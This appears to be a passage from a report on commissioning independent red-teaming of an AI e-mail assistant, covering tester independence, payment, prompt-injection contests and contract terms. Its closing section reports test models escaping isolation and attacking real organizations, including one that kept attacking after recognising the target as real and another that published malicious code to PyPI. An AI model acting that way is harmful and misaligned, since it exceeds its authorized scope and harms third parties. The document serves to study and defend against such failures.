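One customer can't create a central pool for a whole industry, but can copy parts of the arrangement. The customer could list three qualified firms that do no other business with the e-mail company and choose one at random. The company would pay the full fee to a neutral party before the test began. Kalkar and colleagues propose a much larger version, in which a fund governed independently of both AI companies and evaluators would collect fees from the companies, assign the evaluators and pay them. Creating this fund would take legislation. Voluntary funds are easier to set up but less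 secure. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

Random assignment also works better when the testers are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all taking the same standard measurements. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small, and it overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of leading AI companies. A lottery among ten firms of very different skill could easily pick a poor one, so the customer should check competence before drawing lots.

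Back-checks, in which a second team repeats the first team's work, are harder to use in red-teaming than in pollution testing. Two teams measuring the soot in smoke with the same instrument will get roughly the same reading, but a red team's result depends on what its members think of trying. If two honest teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding a flaw, only one of them will find it 48% of the time. Honest testers would therefore often miss out, through bad luck, on a bonus for agreeing with the second team.

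A back-check can still show whether the testers did what they reported. Another tester could replay a random sample of the 600 recorded attempts on the same version of the assistant and compare the outcomes. That would expose invented attempts and successes recorded as failures, though some outcomes will differ even when the records are accurate, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

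The customer could also have someone plant a flaw in the test copy, perhaps by removing one rule from the outgoing filter, and see whether the testers report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work. If the testers don't report the planted flaw, the customer won't know whether they lacked skill or kept quiet, but either is a reason to distrust a clean report.

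The pollution results also show that honest reporting has limits, because plants cut pollution where they expected a penalty. Similarly, an accurate report on the e-mail assistant may change little unless the customer can refuse the product or withhold payment until the company repairs it.

### Four kinds of tester

The table applies the same checks to typical arrangements. Individual contracts vary.

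| | Contractor hired by the company | Non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | The company chooses. | The company usually invites the evaluator, which can decline. | The institute and company agree, unless a law gives the institute powers. | The researcher chooses the product. |
| **Payment** | Company | Often grants, sometimes free model access from developers | Taxpayers | The researcher or an employer |
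| **Scope and method** | Set in the company's contract | Negotiated | Negotiated, or set by law | Up to the researcher, within what an ordinary account allows |
| **Publication** | Company often has a veto | Negotiated | Institute decides, but may leave out details | Researcher decides |
| **Future access** | Next contract depends on the company | Often depends on goodwill | Depends on goodwill unless the law compels access | Company can close the account |
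| **Other ties** | Consulting and repairs | Donors and former colleagues | Political pressure | Rival products and a wish for attention |

A contractor is the most likely choice for a product like the e-mail assistant, but is in the weakest position on most rows of the table. A better contract can fix much of this, most simply by having the customer hire the contractor, with the company's permission to attack the product. The contractor then has a reason to please the customer, who needs the truth. Reputation may also help. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this wasn't enough to keep auditors there honest.

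Non-profit evaluators can turn down work on bad terms. Before taking on a project, Epoch AI, a research non-profit, asks whether the work will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It prefers public work but makes exceptions, such as for sensitive advice to governments. A non-profit's weak point is usually access. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but relied on someone else's infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

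A government institute doesn't need the company's money, but it may need the company's cooperation, as the British and US institutes did with OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union has stronger powers, so a developer can't refuse the European Commission access because it dislikes the verdict. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, 2026, covers how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and selects independent experts, and the technical means developers must use to give access. Because these powers apply to general-purpose models, they may cover the model behind the e-mail assistant but not the rest of the product.

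A joint test may also list many participating institutes when only some of them formed their own view. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models. Singapore and the UK led the testing and analysis. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred, so a buyer should ask who did each.

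Researchers who test a product uninvited come closest to full independence, but they usually have the least access. They have no contract for the company to cancel, though it can still close their accounts or threaten legal action. They get attention for reporting a dramatic flaw and very little for reporting that they found none. A flaw they publish is therefore worth checking, which is easy if they supply a working demonstration, and a buyer can conclude almost nothing from a lack of published flaws.

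### Standards for independent evaluators

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is the closest thing to a common standard for this work. It covers the minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, the research organization RAND and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

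According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the conditions, evaluators need enough access to the system, which means at least open-ended queries and ideally the model's internals, and enough time and computing power to explore and repeat their tests. They must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results, and be open about how they worked. Kalkar and colleagues add, from the same document, that anyone who owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation.

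Evaluators wrote AEF-1, so its conditions are ones evaluators want, but a buyer wants most of them too. The standard applies to a specific evaluation, not to an organization's general reputation, so a customer can ask the e-mail company's testers to state in their report whether this test met each condition. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 is written for an evaluator who already has access, and doesn't settle whether the evaluator can keep it for the next version.

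US states have started to write independence into law. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to undergo yearly audits by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. In September 2026, California set up a system for designating independent verification organizations, which must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but the state doesn't require any AI company to use one.

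### Independent incentives and independent methods

An outsider may be more willing to report a flaw than the company's own team, and may also look in different places. A simple calculation, using only illustrative numbers, can separate the two benefits.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the e-mail assistant has a serious flaw, and that testers never report a flaw that isn't there. If the flaw exists, any tester has a 60% chance of finding it. If the company's internal team finds it, there is only a 70% chance that they report it, because of the pressures the Boeing survey described. If an outsider on good terms finds it, the chance is 95%.

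Suppose 100 of 200 products like this have a flaw. The internal team finds and reports 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the flaws, so it passes 58 flawed products along with the 100 sound ones. A product that passes therefore has a 58 / 158, or about 37%, chance of having a flaw. The outsider finds and reports 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the flaws and passes 43 flawed products, so the chance of a flaw after a pass is 43 / 143, or about 30%.

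If both testers examine the product with unrelated methods, a flaw gets through only when both fail to report it. The chance of that is 0.58 × 0.43, or about 0.25. About 25 flawed products then pass for every 100 sound ones, so a product that passes both testers still has about a 20% chance of being flawed.

If the two have the same blind spots, they miss the same 40 flaws, and neither can report them. Both find the other 60, and the chance that both stay silent about any given one is only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, which adds about one more unreported flaw. That gives 41 / 141, or about 29%.

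| Who passed the product | Flawed products that pass, out of 100 | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it | 100 | 50% |
| Internal team | 58 | 37% |
| Outsider | 43 | 30% |
| Both, with unrelated methods | 25 | 20% |
| Both, with the same blind spots | 41 | 29% |

Better incentives lower the figure from 37% to 30%, but they can't lower it much further. Even a tester that reported every flaw it found would leave a chance of about 29%, because it would still miss 40% of the flaws. Lowering the chance to 20% requires a tester that looks for different things.

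Using different methods doesn't help much either if one person can suppress all the findings. Suppose a company runs two internal teams with unrelated methods, and a single manager decides whether their findings are released. Together the teams find 84% of the flaws, but the manager releases only 70% of those. After a pass from both teams, there is still a 29% chance of a flaw, the same as after a pass from an honest outsider who repeats the internal team's work.

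The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, lists "robust methodological independence" among the benefits outside assessment can offer. In this example, it is the larger benefit. But a developer can bring in new methods while still controlling what the outsiders publish, so the phrase gives a buyer no assurance about incentives.

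Real testers will overlap partly, so the answer for two of them would be between 20% and 29%. The gap between 0.7 and 0.95 is a guess, and it may be too small. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors reported violations in about 15% of readings, while the back-checks found them in about 44%. The auditors therefore reported roughly one violation for every three real ones, although some may simply not have measured. If an internal team reported only a third of the flaws it found, the chance of a flaw after a pass would be about 44%, so its verdict would be almost worthless.

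The customer can get different methods by picking testers whose background differs from the in-house team's. If the company's testers all specialize in attacking language models, the outsider could be someone who breaks into ordinary software or who knows how invoice fraud works. A firm founded by the company's former testers might report everything it found and still find mostly the same problems as the in-house team.

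### Testers inside the company

Some security standards accept internal testers if they are separate enough from the people whose work they test. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, lets a qualified internal tester or an outside firm run the tests, provided the tester has "organizational independence." In practice, the people who build or run a system shouldn't test it.

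European banking rules are stricter. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing banks with realistic simulated attacks, originally required outside testers. In 2025 the ECB revised it to match the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which allows internal testers if the financial supervisor approves and has checked their resources and possible conflicts of interest. An outside firm must still supply the intelligence about likely attackers, and the institution must use outside testers for every third test. The most important banks must use outside testers every time.

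There is some evidence that separation inside a company helps. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one credit rating agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. In the example above, if separation raised the internal team's chance of reporting a flaw from 0.7 to 0.85, the chance of a flaw after a pass would fall from 37% to 33%.

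Being separate on the organization chart doesn't guarantee that a test team is independent. If the product manager can cut its budget, the team has little independence. The customer should ask who decides the test lead's pay and promotion, and whether the lead can take a finding to the board or the customer without the product manager's consent.

Even a well-separated internal team is better suited to testing weekly updates than to replacing the outside test, because its members still work for the company that sells the product.

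### Close collaboration and distance

Working closely with a company, as UK AISI did with OpenAI, probably helps testers find more flaws. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026 and committed to "embedding" independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges.

They are skeptical of the arrangement because they think it encourages evaluation on the developers' terms, and they report that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten its independence. They are affiliated with evaluation organizations, which would benefit from the publicly mandated market they propose. Still, the risk they describe is plausible, since testers who spend every day with the engineers may start to see flaws the way the engineers do.

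*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as manageable with a good agreement covering access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection. The paper warns that giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment or its credibility, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with the company. Rotation probably isn't enough by itself, since auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite the three-year limit.

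The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose working closely with the engineers raises a tester's chance of finding a flaw from 0.6 to 0.8, but lowers the chance of reporting a flaw once found from 0.95 to 0.7. The close tester then reports 56% of flaws and the distant one 57%, so the extra access doesn't help. If the close tester kept the 0.95 chance of reporting, a pass would leave only a 19% chance of a flaw, which is about as good as having two testers with unrelated methods.

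It is uncertain whether people can stay impartial when they work closely with a client. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their results show that better incentives can change what auditors report, but those auditors spent only about a day at each plant in each season, far less contact than someone working inside a company for months would have.

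One solution is to give the two jobs to different people. The two testers who attack the e-mail assistant in the first 12 days can talk to the engineers every day, see the filter's verdicts and help with repairs. They should send their findings to the customer and the company at the same time, so that nobody can leave one out unnoticed. The tester who arrives on day 13 should have no earlier dealings with the company and should write the verdict on the repaired product. If the customer can choose only one of the three testers, it should choose the one who writes the verdict.

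## Deciding what to pay external testers for

A customer can pay testers by the day, for winning a contest or for each flaw they find, and testers will tend to do more of whatever earns them money. The customer also has to decide whether to pay at all, because people will attack some AI products for free.

In a 2026 challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval let anyone e-mail his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. According to Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 6,000 attempts failed. The model usage cost $500, or about eight cents per attempt, and the volume of e-mail got a Google account suspended. Willison thinks developers' training has made such attacks much harder, but he warns that 6,000 failures don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack could succeed. Participants averaged only about three attempts each, so most probably gave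 up early.

### What payment adds

In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. When the company opened its public contest platform in 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually defeat even the best-guarded ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take much more technical skill to set up. Fredrikson's company sells access to skilled testers, so he benefits if customers think such testers are scarce. But he also says that an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience.

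Volunteers also choose what to attack. Many would enjoy making the e-mail assistant leak a secret, but few would spend a weekend checking whether it passes on false bank details in Portuguese, and even fewer would come back a month later to repeat an old attack on a repaired version. A company can require paid testers to do both the Portuguese checks and the retest.

A paid contract can also require testers to keep detailed records. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI asks its red teamers to document the exact prompts and outputs, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. Engineers need this information to reproduce a flaw, but recording it is tedious. The fee can also cover documenting failed attempts, which volunteers have little reason to write down.

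### How payment can distort a test

A tester who wants another contract may be lenient with the company, as the Gujarat auditors were. Paying for each flaw gives the tester a reason to report more, but can reward the wrong work.

Suppose a tester has 40 hours and can either find 20 minor flaws at two hours each or spend all the time looking for one serious flaw, with a 30% chance of success. If every flaw pays $500, the tester would earn $10,000 from the minor flaws but only $150 on average from looking for the serious one. The payment for the serious flaw would have to be about $33,000 for the average earnings to match.

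Bounty programs deal with this by paying far more for severe flaws and excluding trivial ones. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. Somebody still has to read every report to decide whether it qualifies, and AI tools have made reports easier to produce.

Another drawback of paying by the flaw is that the work becomes less attractive as the product becomes more secure. If the e-mail assistant has only one well-hidden flaw, a bounty hunter may earn more by attacking a weaker product. A tester on a fixed fee is paid for the search even if there are no flaws to find.

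### Four ways to pay

| Form | What earns money | What it tends to leave untested | Access it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-fee engagement** | Days worked on an agreed scope, including days that find nothing | Anything outside the scope, and later versions | Black-box or gray-box, since a few named people can read confidential documents |
| **Prize contest** | Doing well under published scoring rules | Harms that are hard to score, slow attacks and repairs | Usually black-box, on a copy of the product |
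| **Bug bounty** | A valid report of a flaw that qualifies | Surfaces that are difficult or pay badly | Black-box, on the live product |
| **Standing contract** | Testing each important new version | Whatever the same testers keep overlooking | Gray-box, since the testers already know the design |

Contest organizers can allow more access if they limit who takes part. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's public contests use models with their guardrails on, while its private contests sometimes use unguarded models. The private contests are open only to vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

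Bounty terms show which flaws a company most wants outsiders to find. In 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward for a conventional security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it has since risen to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. OpenAI's separate bounty for AI-specific flaws in its agents initially paid up to $7,500, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. Someone who can find both kinds has a strong reason to look for conventional flaws first.

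A bounty may also cover only some versions of a product. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but researchers must apply and be accepted. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, 2026, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. Companies can also pause bounties. According to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty.

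The largest rewards are a poor guide to typical payments. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The average was about $7,900 per report, and the largest reward was $200,000. The number of researchers paid rose from 344 the year before to 562, while the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. A prize pool can also be much larger than the eventual payout. Microsoft (2025) offered up to $5 million for its 2026 Zero Day Quest contest, but the year's payouts from live hacking events, including that contest, were $2.3 million, according to eSecurity Planet.

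If the e-mail company says its bounty has received no valid reports, the customer should ask how many people tried, for how long and on which surfaces. The company may not know, since bounty hunters rarely report failed attempts.

### What $40,000 bought in a public competition

The Gray Swan contest in which people hijacked all 13 models offers a rare chance to work out what attacks cost. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing the attack to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

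The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing the prize pool by the published totals gives these costs:

| | Number | Prize money for each |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 464 | $86 |
| Attempts | 271,588 | $0.15 |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 67,634 | $0.59 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | $4.63 |

At 15 cents per attempt, a success costs about $1.70 against Gemini and about $30 against Claude, because attempts succeed less often against Claude.

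These figures leave out most of the cost. If each attempt took one minute, the participants worked about 4,500 hours, and the prizes came to less than $9 an hour. Gray Swan also had to build 41 scenarios and a scoring system, somebody had to pay to run the models, and developers and government institutes contributed staff time. The prize money didn't cover repairs or retesting.

The successes also differ from flaws in a finished product. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker often couldn't. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their extra filters. It ran each attack only once per model during the contest, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them. Some successes were near-copies, including one family of 63 that worked across 21 scenarios, so a buyer paying per success could have paid 63 times for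 one underlying weakness.

A company that didn't sponsor the contest can still use some of the results. Gray Swan published its test software and 95 attacks, and it offers to test models on a larger set of 2,679 successful attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), from an earlier challenge, released all 208,095 unique attacks that 839 participants submitted against a simulated e-mail assistant. The e-mail company should try these before paying someone to rediscover them, though its filter may already have been tuned to them.

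Gray Swan has held more rounds since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. The March paper remains the most detailed public account of the series. In October, Gray Swan launched the Indirect Prompt Injection Black contest with $300,000 in prizes, seven and a half times the earlier pool. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as sponsors. Reflection says contestants attack models inside the software that runs them as agents in real products, which should make the results more relevant to a buyer.

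### How much testing to buy

In the March results, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants didn't run out of successful attacks. If the contest had stopped halfway, it would have produced about half as many successes, with no sign that the other half were still to come.

A count of successful attacks therefore depends heavily on how much testing someone paid for. If one supplier's testers found 10 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts and another's found 30 in 6,000, the second product did better, assuming similar testers and rules. A practical limit on testing is the effort available to the attacker described in the scope, such as one month and $5,000 for the stranger who sends an e-mail, since the customer can't wait for the successes to stop. The testers could also stop after several days without finding a new kind of attack.

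A short test may end before testers find the most effective strategy. The two testers of the e-mail assistant would have stopped at 600 attempts, but for several models, successes started rising faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found an effective strategy and then reused it.

The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and a similar share of successes. The top 50 by attempts averaged nearly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. If the same people led on both measures, their success rate per attempt was about average, and they stood out mainly for their persistence. Originality was also concentrated, with four of the five most widely effective families of attack each coming from a single person.

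For the e-mail assistant, hiring two or three persistent people for several weeks therefore makes more sense than hiring 30 for an afternoon. But choosing the right ones is difficult. If the customer had picked two of the 464 participants at random, the chance of getting anyone from the top 50 would have been only 20%. The customer should ask candidates for past findings and contest results. Kahn reports that Gray Swan gives participants on its new platform training certificates and invites the best performers to work on commercial tests.

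### What automated attackers can replace

Software can make thousands of attempts, so a buyer shouldn't pay a person's daily rate for simple repetition. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes two free tools. PyRIT is mainly for security researchers probing a finished system from the outside, while RAMPART, which builds on it, is for engineers. The e-mail company could use such tools to repeat known attacks after every update.

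More advanced attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. Reflection paid Gray Swan to test its Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual prompt injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one succeeded. Reflection had also run two tests of its own in which every attack used one fixed template. Beam's failure rates in those tests were 3.1% and 3.6%, and fell to 0.3% and zero after Reflection added a short safety policy to the agent's instructions. Reflection's results aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's because the tests used different software and scenarios, but Reflection acknowledges that its fixed attack doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

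Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarizes a December 2025 study with Stanford in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human testers in real penetration testing, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this result because it sells automated testing, and the study concerned conventional computer systems. In a product like the e-mail assistant, finding traditional software flaws may therefore be easier to automate than judging whether a misleading message would fool a customer.

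People still find things that automated searches miss, as UK AISI's testers did with GPT-5.6, although those testers also had deep access, so the comparison isn't purely between people and software. Automated attackers also depend on human ideas. Shade learned partly from attacks that people had used in Gray Swan's contests. It also trained against Claude models, so it may be less effective against others.

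Reflection bought both kinds of testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records 1,000 hours of human red-teaming through the company Handshake and 500 through Mercor. The testing covered 13 categories of harm, including weapons, self-harm and privacy. If Reflection divided the hours evenly, each category got about 115. Prompt injection wasn't one of the 13, and for that Reflection relied on its own tests, Shade and the public contests.

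The e-mail company could divide the work similarly, with software repeating old attacks and trying thousands of variations while people look for new routes and chains of flaws. The testers' invoice should show how much of the work was automated, because the company is buying something very different if software generated 10,000 attempts than if people wrote them by hand.

### What Microsoft's outside alliance buys

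Companies can also fund outside experts without ordering a test. In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The company argues that no internal team can match the range of languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills needed to test advanced AI.

As part of the alliance, Microsoft made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. It sets no deliverables and doesn't tie the research to its products. NYU's alignment group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), and the University of Washington received the same amount, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). If every laboratory received that much, the gifts total $450,000.

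The gifts support independent research and put Microsoft in touch with people it might otherwise struggle to find. Because the money has no conditions, the laboratories have less reason to please Microsoft than a contractor would, though they may hope for another gift. But they also don't have to attack a particular product, record the results or retest a fix, so a university's membership in the alliance doesn't show that it has tested Microsoft's products.

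The other part of the alliance, which is closer to a standing contract, is a network Microsoft is building of specialists who can join its red-teaming directly when a test needs their knowledge. The e-mail company could do the same on a small scale by keeping a list of people to call, such as an invoice-fraud investigator and a Portuguese-speaking tester, and paying them by the day.

### A sample budget for the e-mail assistant

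The budget below covers one year and assumes the assistant can read contracts and send mail without approval. All amounts are illustrative, including the daily rate of $1,500. Someone other than the e-mail company should control the payments.

| Item | What it pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed engagement** | Two testers for 12 days, including a written record of failed attempts | $36,000 |
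| **First retest** | A new tester for three days after repairs | $4,500 |
| **Later retests** | Three more rounds of three days: one if the first repairs fail, and two after major updates | $13,500 |
| **Bounty rewards** | One reward of $10,000 and two of $2,500 | $15,000 |
| **Bounty administration** | Four days of checking reports | $6,000 |
| **Total** | | **$75,000** |

The fixed engagement takes nearly half the money because it is the only item that guarantees work on every surface in the scope. It costs $40,500, including the first retest. If the testers made only 600 attempts, each would cost $67.50, or about 450 times the prize money per attempt in the March competition. That would be poor value for typing variations of known attacks. The price makes more sense if software does that work and the testers read the design documents, combine flaws and explain what they find.

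The budget sets aside $18,000, or 24% of the total, for retesting so that the company can't spend everything on the first report. If the first repairs work, the company can spend the money for the extra round on a test after another update.

The bounty should open only after the product passes its first retest. Otherwise, the company may pay outsiders for flaws that the hired testers would have found anyway. The $10,000 reward could go to an attack in which an e-mail from a stranger makes the live assistant send out a planted confidential document. The smaller rewards could go to attacks that get past one important defense without leaking the document. The company also needs a plan for when the money runs out, because a researcher who finds a flaw after that should still have a reason to report it.

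A customer with only $45,000 could drop the bounty and the later retests, which would leave $4,500 for one more round after a major update. If the customer cut the first retest instead, it would have a list of flaws and only the company's word that it had fixed them.

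## Writing the contract and containing the test

Testers need written permission, because breaking into a computer system without it is a crime in most countries. The contract should also settle who does what if the test goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organizations' systems. One cause was a misunderstanding between a developer and its contractor about whether the test machines could reach the internet.

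### Nine terms to agree in advance

The customer, the e-mail company and the testers should all sign the terms. The time limits below are examples.

| Term | What to write for the e-mail assistant | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized targets** | Testers may attack the listed accounts, mailboxes and web pages, and nothing else. | They attack a system the company doesn't own, or skip a surface for fear of breaking the law. |
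| **Stop conditions** | Testing stops if a stranger's data appears or mail reaches an unlisted address. Either side can halt it by phone. | Testers carry on after harming a real person because nobody knows who decides. |
| **Data handling** | Only named people can open the records, which the testers encrypt and keep for a year. | A thief gets a list of working attacks, or no record is left when someone asks what happened. |
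| **Exemption from bans** | Accounts are exempt on days 8–12 only. | Testers spend paid days opening new accounts, or the bans never face a real test. |
| **Frozen version** | Version 4.1, its underlying model and its filter settings stay the same until the round ends. | The two testers attack different products, and nobody can reproduce their results. |
| **No training on test data** | Engineers don't tune defenses on the attacks during a round, and never see a reserved set. | The retest measures how well the filter recognizes old messages. |
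| **Unexpected leads** | Testers can spend a fifth of their time on surfaces nobody listed. | Testers have to ignore any surface they discover during the test. |
| **Factual corrections** | The company has five working days to point out errors. The testers decide the final wording. | The company negotiates the conclusions, or a real mistake stays in the report. |
| **Publication** | The customer and the company get the full report together. Testers may publish their verdict after 90 days. | A bad result stays secret, or a working attack becomes public before the repair. |

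A company can authorize attacks only on systems it controls. The e-mail assistant sends text to the model developer's servers, and it probably runs on rented computers, so the e-mail company needs written permission from both suppliers. The customer should ask for copies. If the model developer refuses, the testers need to know before they start, because the developer could close the e-mail company's account during the test and shut down the assistant for everyone.

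The e-mail company also has to ask its supplier to keep the same model in place. If a dangerous flaw forces a repair during the test, the testers should record when the change was made and report the results from before and after it separately. METR (2026) handled changes to a document in a similar way when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions separately, explained the differences, and said it would publish an updated review if later changes materially affected its opinions.

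Thieves also target security evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Deleting everything after a few weeks would limit what a thief could take, but it would also destroy evidence. Anthropic discovered one of the incidents described below about seven months after it happened, and only because it still had the records.

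The ban on training needs careful wording, because the company has to learn about every weakness to repair it. But it doesn't need to see every message that exploited a weakness, so the testers could describe each weakness in full and hold back a third of their successful e-mails for the final retest.

### Researchers without a contract

Someone who tests the e-mail assistant uninvited has none of these protections. The terms of service may forbid the research, and the company may suspend the researcher's account after a few hostile messages. The researcher could then lose the conversation records that prove a flaw exists.

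A legal safe harbor is a promise that people who follow stated rules won't face legal action for their research. Researchers also need a promise that the company won't close their accounts, or will reopen them on request. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "targeted" safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would cover only people who follow established best practices and would avoid a liability gap, in which someone harmed by a careless test has nobody to claim against.

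A company may worry that a thief caught in the act will claim to be a researcher. It can mostly prevent this by requiring researchers to attack only their own accounts, stop when they see anyone else's data and report the flaw within a week. A thief who has forwarded a stranger's contract meets none of these conditions. But a company can only give up its own legal claims, so its promise not to sue doesn't protect a researcher from a prosecutor or another customer.

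Bounty programs commonly promise not to sue people who follow their rules, so the protection depends on what the program covers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs for reporting vulnerabilities and provide for public disclosure, according to a comparison by Longpre and colleagues. Only Anthropic's accepts anonymous reports. Google defines four categories of attack through prompts, but its program covers only three. Researchers should check a program's terms before they start, including any on accounts, because a form for submitting reports is not itself a promise of protection. None of these programs permits attacks on another company's product built on the developer's model. The customer can ask the e-mail company to publish its own safe harbor as a condition of purchase.

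### Reporting one flaw to several companies

If a researcher's attack on the e-mail assistant works because of a weakness in the licensed model, other products that use the model probably have the same weakness. The researcher may then have to contact the e-mail company, the model's developer and several competitors, each with a different form. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Many AI researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can also read them.

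FLARE-AI, which the team presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, is an open-source form meant to connect these systems. The team refined it with 49 experts from 32 organizations, and red teamers tried it by reporting real flaws they had already found. The reporter first classifies the problem, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required. The form produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

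The form also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave such guidance.

FLARE-AI makes reporting less work, but it can't protect the reporter from a lawsuit or make a company respond. It also depends on recipients agreeing to take part. The team worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a small company like the one selling the e-mail assistant may not have anyone assigned to read such reports, so the contract should name someone to do it.

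### The incidents in Irregular's tests

AI developers test how well their models can attack computer networks, because criminals might use the same abilities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers usually switch off the filters that would stop ordinary users from launching such attacks, so isolating the test network becomes the main protection for everyone else.

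On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had attacked real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

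These models didn't have to escape. They were working in environments run by Irregular, a security-testing contractor, and the machines had a live internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. The six runs made up three incidents:

- **A shared name.** Irregular had given a fictional company the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it didn't stop in any of the four runs.
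- **A malicious package.** Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the public library for Python software. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **A wide search.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

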